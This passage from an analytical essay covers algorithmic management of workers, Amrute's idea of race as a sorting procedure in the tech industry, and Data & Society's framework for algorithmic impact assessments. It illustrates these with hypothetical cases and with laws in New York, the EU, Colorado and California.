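Next, the chain gives the staff handheld ordering devices, which record how long each table takes. Tomás starts to hurry the elderly regulars who like to talk. The device doesn't record that they come back because of him. Then the chain asks diners to rate their waiter, and some mark Tomás down for his accent. The software gives the busiest shifts, which have the best tips, to the waiters with the highest scores.

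A month later Tomás is earning less. He can't tell whether the cause is his speed, his ratings or a forecast of quiet evenings, so he doesn't know what to dispute. His manager says the system decided. The chain chose what the system would measure and reward, but nobody Tomás can talk to had a part in that choice.

His case includes the four problems in the explainer: surveillance and control, lack of transparency, bias, and blurred accountability. Mateescu and Nguyen add that managing people indirectly helps a company classify them as independent contractors and avoid paying for standard benefits. Their companion explainer, *Workplace Monitoring & Surveillance* (2019), describes how Upwork clients can track freelancers through keystrokes, mouse clicks and screenshots. Time spent planning or discussing an idea produces little of this data and may go unpaid.

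The explainer on algorithmic management summarizes existing research. For *The Constant Boss* (2021), Nguyen spoke with workers, unions, worker rights organizations and privacy specialists, mainly about low-wage and hourly jobs. She found that workers faced faster work, less secure employment and more racial profiling, while employers shifted risks and costs onto them. Workers also had little idea how employers tracked them or used their data, which made it difficult to object. Because unions and rights groups hear about the workplaces where something has gone wrong, their accounts are useful for describing the harms but not for estimating how common they are.

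### What surveys add

LPE Project's *Your Boss is Probably Spying on You* reports survey evidence that employers electronically monitor more than two-thirds of US workers. Workers under more intensive productivity monitoring reported more anxiety and a greater need to work at unsafe speeds, and were more likely to suffer a serious injury. This fits Nguyen's findings but doesn't prove that monitoring causes the injuries, because warehouses are both dangerous and closely monitored, and some of the danger would remain without the monitoring.

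European evidence suggests that software seldom replaces managers entirely. *Algorithmic Management*, an article in the Weizenbaum Institute's journal, cites a representative survey in Spain and Germany in which scheduling was the most common use. The article also follows the sociologist Alex Wood in arguing that most systems combine software with human managers, and that the highly automated control found in ride-hailing is rare. Yet researchers have focused most on warehouses and on ride-hailing and similar platforms, as Wood (2021) noted in *Algorithmic Management*, written for the European Commission. Someone who reads only the best-known cases will probably overestimate how automated management is. In most workplaces, Tomás would still have a human manager, who may have more power to change the schedule than the example assumes.

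Research has since expanded to more kinds of work. *It's Always a Losing Game* (2024) examines surveillance across sectors, including of workers whom employers previously did not monitor. Labor Futures has shifted its focus from monitoring toward the wider economy. According to Data & Society's *Beyond the Hype*, the organization's primer *Last Place in the AI-First Economy* attributes AI's hold on the workforce to "weaponized efficiency", institutional capture, the erosion of occupations, and racial and structural inequity. This claim is much broader than the explainer's, and the word "weaponized" assumes that the efficiency is harmful. *(404) Job Not Found* has a narrower subject, how Black workers in Atlanta are being trained for AI. Amrute has also turned to creative workers through the lab on AI, ethics and creative labor at Parsons.

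### Race as a sorting procedure

Amrute's main work on this subject is about the people who write software. *Bored Techies Being Casually Racist* (Amrute, 2020) draws on observation in technology offices and interviews with programmers over five years. It covers Berlin, where Amrute lived from 2002 to 2004 and which she later visited, and Seattle, where she had lived since 2008. The article also appeared in Portuguese as *Raça como Algoritmo*.

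The paper opens with a defaced company poster in a Seattle office elevator. Someone had drawn large red bindis, the mark many Indian women wear on the forehead, on everyone in it. Sid, an Indian American programmer, photographed the poster and guessed that a bored tech worker was being "casually racist". His friend Reshma, who had come from India on a temporary visa, thought an Indian might have done it. None of the friends reported the drawing, and one joked that the company would just hang up another poster explaining how not to deface posters.

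Amrute connects two meanings of "casual", as in offhand racism and temporary work. American companies use the H-1B visa to hire skilled foreigners, who lose the right to stay if they leave their employer without another sponsor. These workers therefore have good reason to keep quiet about bad treatment, and employers can put them on routine projects and replace them when the projects end.

Managers in Berlin told Amrute that Indian and Chinese programmers suited routine work because they were good at mathematics, enjoyed repetition and came from crowded places where competition made them industrious. Giving these programmers the dull work looks like good management to anyone who believes such racial stereotypes.

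The same managers also valued Indian programmers for being Indian. One hoped they would have insights into the Indian market. Rajeshwari, who fixed faulty code in Berlin, wore headphones to hear the sound her program made when it reached an error. She learned to leave one ear uncovered for colleagues' questions, such as why Indians love monkeys and why red is an auspicious color. She felt she had to know the answers, which gave her a second job she had not been hired for.

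Companies removed openly racist remarks. In 2017, an anonymous employee of a company with a Seattle office complained on the company's message board about Indian colleagues' body odor, and the post disappeared within half an hour. Amrute argues that deleting such remarks lets a company treat racism as coming from outside while its division of labor stays the same. Hostility toward visa holders continued elsewhere. In one video, a self-described Ohio programmer filmed Indian families in a park and presented them as an invasion.

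Amrute calls this flexible sorting, which divides and ranks workers according to context, *race-as-algorithm*. The idea builds on *Encoding Race, Encoding Class*, where she argued that the industry hides programmers' bodies and histories by presenting their work as purely mental and neutral. The observation that Berlin managers saw Indian programmers as a source of future earnings also comes from the book. The article adds material on Seattle, the hostility outside the office and a much longer history.

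That history begins on British plantations, where contract workers from India and China replaced enslaved people after abolition in 1834. It continues through the guest workers who rebuilt West German cities and reaches the temporary visa for programmers that Germany introduced in 2000. Amrute's colonial argument needs this kind of case-by-case account. The German link is the strongest, because the 2000 program drew on both the guest worker scheme and the H-1B. The link from plantations to Seattle rests more on resemblance, since both cases involve short contracts and a belief that Asian workers are docile.

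### What the word "algorithm" adds

Amrute's concept explains how the same Indian programmer can be prized for cultural knowledge in one meeting and treated as replaceable in the next. An account of discrimination that says only that employers treat Indian programmers worse because of their race leaves this out. Her concept also explains why deleting an offensive post changes so little, since workers are sorted this way even when nobody says anything offensive. The idea extends to other categories as well. In *Racist Tropes and Labor Discipline*, a lecture for Microsoft, Amrute described caste discrimination in the industry as a related phenomenon.

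However, older terms such as "stereotype" and "institutional racism" already describe much of what Amrute means by race as an algorithm. An algorithm in the ordinary sense has definite inputs and steps, so someone who knows them can work out the result. Amrute doesn't specify inputs or steps for race, and her concept can't predict which programmer will get which project. It works as a metaphor, but it can mislead readers into thinking that software assigned Rajeshwari her work, when managers and visa rules did. The article is therefore not evidence about algorithmic management.

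Separating the effect of race from that of the visa is harder. Reshma had a temporary visa and Sid grew up in California, but the article doesn't compare the projects their employers gave them. A study could compare four groups of equally experienced programmers: Indians on temporary visas, white Europeans on the same visas, Indian Americans, and white Americans. If both groups of visa holders got the dull projects, the visa would explain most of the difference in assignments. If both Indian groups got them and the Europeans didn't, Amrute's case for race would be much stronger.

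## Accountability, from measured impacts to answerable institutions

A study that separated race from visa status would show which programmers get the dull work, but it wouldn't oblige any employer to change anything. In 2021, five researchers at Data & Society wrote a conference paper and a longer report on who could impose such an obligation. Both discuss the *algorithmic impact assessment*, a documented process for judging what an algorithmic system may do to people and who must answer for it. Amrute was research director when they came out, but the argument is the researchers' own.

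### Harms and the numbers that stand in for them

*Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability*, a conference paper by Metcalf, Moss and colleagues, distinguishes a harm, which people suffer, from an *impact*, which an assessment constructs to have something to measure. An environmental assessment might estimate how much of a toxin a project will add to a river. The harm is that a child who drinks the water falls behind at school. Connecting the two takes a chemist who knows how the toxin moves through groundwater, a clinician who knows what it does to the body, and a psychologist who knows how exposed children learn.

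Institutions need such stand-ins because harms depend on people's circumstances, while a standard measure gives companies, regulators and scientists from different fields the same thing to argue about. But the measure can come to suit the organization and no longer reflect what people experience. A company can then improve its number while leaving everyone as badly off as before, so Metcalf and colleagues want impacts kept as close as possible to harms.

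Hiring shows how much the two can differ. Suppose an employer's software selects 50 of 100 applicants from one group for interviews and 40 of 100 from another. The ratio of the two selection rates is 0.8, or four-fifths. US agencies adopted a rule of thumb in 1978 that treats a ratio below four-fifths as a sign of discrimination, so this software just passes.

Ines, an applicant from the second group, is one of the 60 the software turned down. It marked her down for a two-year gap in her résumé, when she was nursing her father. If it had picked her instead of someone else from her group, the ratio would still be 0.8, so the ratio can't show whether the software judged her fairly.

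It can also hide a large difference between the groups. Suppose 50 people in each group could do the job well. The tool picks 45 of them and five weaker applicants from the first group, and 20 of them and 20 weaker applicants from the second. It overlooks 10% of the good candidates in the first group and 60% in the second, but the ratio is still 0.8. An auditor who measured errors would catch this, so choosing a better impact to measure helps. But no group statistic would give Ines the reason for her rejection or anyone to appeal to.

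Greater accuracy wouldn't prevent every harm either. The longer report, Data & Society's *Assembling Accountability*, describes a "specification dilemma" in which a system can do harm by failing and also by working exactly as its makers intended. A false match by a facial recognition system can put an innocent person in jail, but even a system that never made a mistake could frighten people away from a protest.

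### Ten components

To find out what an assessment needs, the researchers compared five established kinds. Fiscal assessments estimate what a development will cost a city, and environmental ones what it will do to land, air, water and wildlife. Human rights assessments examine a company's operations. Data protection assessments are a European legal requirement for risky uses of personal data, and US federal agencies carry out privacy assessments of their own systems. The researchers read the history, laws and finished reports of each field and found ten components in all five:

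| Component | What it settles | One way it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Source of legitimacy | Which law or accepted norm backs the assessment | The law is so vague that companies regulate themselves |
| Actor and forum | Who must explain themselves, and who can judge them | One organization plays both parts |
| Catalyzing event | What triggers an assessment | Exemptions let developers avoid it |
| Time frame | Whether it comes before or after launch, and how often | It comes too late to prevent the harm |
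| Public access | Who can read the results | Secrecy or technical language shuts people out |
| Public consultation | Whose evidence the assessors hear | People give up their time and nothing changes |
| Method | How the assessors investigate | A checklist for developers misses effects outside the company |
| Assessors | Who does the work | They need the client's goodwill |
| Impacts | What they measure | A common metric leaves some harms out |
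| Harms and redress | What people suffer, and what remedy they get | People with an unmeasured harm can't report it |

The actor and the forum are the most important parts of an accountability relationship. Data & Society takes both terms from Mark Bovens, who defined accountability as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum. The forum can question the actor and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences.

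When Anadarko Petroleum wanted to drill dozens of gas wells on federal land in Wyoming in 2014, it hired consultants to assess the damage. They compared its plan with a smaller one and with no drilling. The Bureau of Land Management, which didn't work for the company, then took public comments and decided whether to grant or refuse a permit.

Facebook had no such forum in 2018, when it commissioned a human rights assessment of its part in the violence in Myanmar. The consulting firm BSR interviewed about 60 people there, along with Facebook employees, and described effects on rights such as security and privacy. Over half a million Rohingya had fled to Bangladesh, yet the word "refugee" never appears in the assessment. Facebook could decide for itself which findings to act on.

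Outsiders sometimes force a change. When Germany planned a contact-tracing app during the COVID-19 pandemic, an interest group published its own data protection assessment, and scientists and scholars criticized the plan in an open letter. The public health authority then changed how the app would handle data. The critics had to organize this public consultation themselves, but it is a better example than most official ones.

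### What Ines would need

Several components apply to Ines's case. Public access could let her learn that software screened her application and read what an assessor found. Consultation before launch might have included people who care for relatives, who would probably have asked how the tool treats gaps in employment. Redress would give her the reasons for the decision and a person with authority to reverse it. All of these depend on the forum, because the employer can ignore them unless a regulator or court can make it comply.

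The framework doesn't specify how strong each part must be. Data & Society deliberately doesn't recommend a single arrangement, because the right measurements depend on who has to answer to whom. It wants a broad range of participants to settle the design by consensus.

Relying on consensus is the weakest part of the proposal. The employer, the software vendor and the rejected applicants want different things, and only the applicants lose by waiting. In their own history of environmental assessment, the researchers give much of the credit to lawsuits in which opponents had courts decide what counts as an adequate assessment. Consensus also requires someone to speak for rejected applicants, who have even less in common than refugees sharing a camp.

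Lawsuits have limits too. The report cites the Dakota Access oil pipeline as a project halted after courts found its environmental assessment inadequate, but an appeals court let the oil keep flowing. Citing scholars of environmental racism, the report also notes that assessors have often failed to consider other sites for dangerous facilities, which left places near minority communities as the only "viable" ones. An assessment can therefore follow the law and still leave the burden on the same people.

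### Audits and ethics teams

Researchers and companies already audited algorithmic systems, and Data & Society sorts these audits by the auditor's relation to the developer. ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS was a third-party audit, done by outsiders who could see only the system's outputs. The developer could respond with technical arguments based on its knowledge of the design, and ProPublica could not make it change anything. Hired auditors see more, but they answer to the client and may be unable to publish their findings.

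More audits don't necessarily settle the matter. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses a tool that scores reports of child abuse to help staff decide which to investigate. Internal reviews, a fairness audit, an ethics review and a critical study by the political scientist Virginia Eubanks all examined the tool, often with conflicting results. The researchers conclude that only a forum with recognized authority can turn such findings into a decision. A forum could decide which evidence should count, but people would still disagree about whether the county should score families at all.

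Internal auditors have the best access. They can record where the training data came from, which uses the developers ruled out, and why the developers preferred one kind of error to another. The researchers expect such records to make up much of any serious assessment, and note that companies often know little about the models they have already released. But the researchers don't count voluntary auditing as accountability, because the people who make the decisions also judge those decisions.

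Emanuel Moss and Jacob Metcalf, who worked on both 2021 publications, had already studied the people who do this work. For *Ethics Owners* (2020), they interviewed staff responsible for ethics at technology companies. These employees had to fit their concerns into the company's existing procedures and commercial aims. An ethics owner may know a product better than any regulator does, but their budget and influence depend on the company whose plans they question. On The Good Robot, Amrute discussed a related problem, the effects of product teams holding most of the power in technology companies.

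Internal work is still useful. An ethics owner who spots the problem with résumé gaps during design could spare Ines the rejection, which is better than an appeal. But if the product team overrules the ethics owner, no one has to tell Ines or a regulator.

### The case against broad assessment

A broad assessment takes time and money. Only a small share of federal projects need a full environmental impact statement, but the White House Council on Environmental Quality found that those completed between 2010 and 2018 took four and a half years on average. An employer might replace its hiring software twice in that time. Large companies can afford assessors more easily than small ones.

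Data & Society's researchers acknowledge that using more methods can reveal more impacts but costs more, and that consultation asks for work from people who may have little time. They suggest paying some of the people consulted. They also warn that companies may produce a superficial checklist when a law lets them choose how to show compliance.

Canada's assessment for government agencies is an electronic questionnaire that produces a risk score. It asks, for example, whether the effects of a decision are reversible. Critics objected that agencies complete it themselves, with no guarantee that they have the expertise. The questionnaire is quick and may help an agency choose between vendors, but it gives the people affected no forum. Canada's defence department decided that it didn't need to complete the assessment for a hiring-diversity tool because the tool didn't make the final decision.

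One alternative is a narrow audit with a few clear numbers, which New York City requires under Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023. Employers that use certain automated hiring tools must get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify applicants. The auditor compares selection rates by sex, race and ethnicity, much as in Ines's case. The law sets no passing score and gives rejected applicants no right to an explanation or an appeal.

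For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Metcalf and colleagues checked 391 employers and found 18 published audits and 13 notices to applicants. The rest did not necessarily break the law, because some may have used no such software, and the law covers only tools that carry substantial weight in a decision. Employers judge for themselves whether their tools do, so an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is exempt or ignoring the law.

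New York's experience weakens the case for narrow audits, since even a simple requirement produced few of them. It also supports the researchers' points about exemptions and weak forums. But it can't show that a broader assessment would have worked better, and employers that avoid a simple audit would have even more reason to avoid an expensive one.

### Reasons and appeals in law

Data & Society thought the European Union's first draft of its AI Act, from April 2021, resembled industrial safety rules more than impact assessment. The draft relied heavily on developers to vouch for themselves and offered few opportunities for consultation or redress. The version the EU adopted in 2024 partly addressed this criticism. It requires some organizations, chiefly public bodies and private providers of public services, to assess how high-risk systems would affect fundamental rights before using them.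 It also gives people a right to an explanation when such a system contributes to a decision that significantly affects them.

Under that version, an ordinary private employer could reject Ines without assessing the tool's effect on fundamental rights, but would owe her an explanation. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them.

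Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024, came closer to what Ines needs. It required employers to assess high-risk systems and tell a rejected applicant the main reasons. The applicant could correct wrong data and appeal, with a human reviewing the decision where technically feasible. Only the state attorney general could enforce the law, so Ines couldn't have sued under it. In August 2025, the legislature postponed the law before it took effect.

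Both laws show that legislators can write requirements for reasons and appeals into AI law, though the delays suggest that getting such requirements into force is harder.

### Amrute on two California bills

Amrute's own writing on governance is more specific about the forum. In *Want to Know About the Future of AI Equity?*, Amrute (2023) argued that two bills then before the California legislature would reinforce each other. SB-403 would have named caste in the state's anti-discrimination laws, and AB-331 would have banned automated decision tools that discriminate on any ground protected by California law. If both passed, caste discrimination would become illegal in decisions made with automated tools as well as in those made by managers.

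AB-331 contained several components that New York's law lacks. Companies that build or use tools for hiring, credit or sentencing would have had to send California's Civil Rights Department assessments describing each tool's purpose, data, likely adverse effects and safeguards. These assessments would have been public, whereas a 2019 bill in the US Congress would have let companies decide whether to publish theirs. State prosecutors could have sued over discrimination, and from 2026 individuals could have done so too.

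Amrute explained how a tool could discriminate by caste without any record of an applicant's caste. Hiring software modeled on current employees may favor certain colleges, and some colleges have historically excluded oppressed castes. Tenant-screening software might likewise use language or neighborhood as a stand-in for caste. This mechanism is plausible, but Amrute acknowledged that little research existed on automation and caste bias, and she presented the bills as a way to start finding out.

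An auditor can't compare selection rates by caste without knowing each applicant's caste, which employers rarely record. Asking applicants about their caste might expose the people the law is meant to protect. To avoid collecting anyone's data, auditors could send in invented résumés that differ only in signs of caste, such as a surname or a college. They would need people who know those signs well, which is a practical reason to involve affected communities.

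Opponents of SB-403 feared that it would encourage discrimination against South Asian Hindus. Amrute replied that the bill added to existing protections and that discrimination by race or religion would remain illegal. Her reply addresses the legal objection, but not the worry that employers would become suspicious of Hindu applicants. She also hoped the bill would signal to companies that caste matters, and so help workers on temporary visas come forward. That might help, but these workers would still depend on their employers for the right to stay in the country.

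Neither bill became law. AB-331 died in the Assembly's appropriations committee the month the article appeared, and a successor bill failed in 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB-403 in October 2023, saying that existing law already prohibited caste discrimination. In October 2025, California began enforcing regulations that explicitly apply its employment discrimination law to automated systems. These regulations achieve part of AB-331's purpose but do not include its public assessments.

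Amrute has also written about AI for academic readers. The New School's faculty page lists an essay called "Thinking the Unthinkable in AI", in the geography journal *Antipode*, and a handbook chapter on how people frame AI's effects on work.

The California article is about discrimination and takes no position on whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, but the idea of an actor and a forum also applies to that debate. A developer that tests its own model for dangerous abilities, and alone decides whether the results are acceptable, is judging itself just as Facebook did over Myanmar. The other components would need a different balance, because redress would do little good after a catastrophe, whereas Ines can still benefit from an appeal after the software has rejected her. The assessment would have to come before release, and the forum would need the power to block the release.
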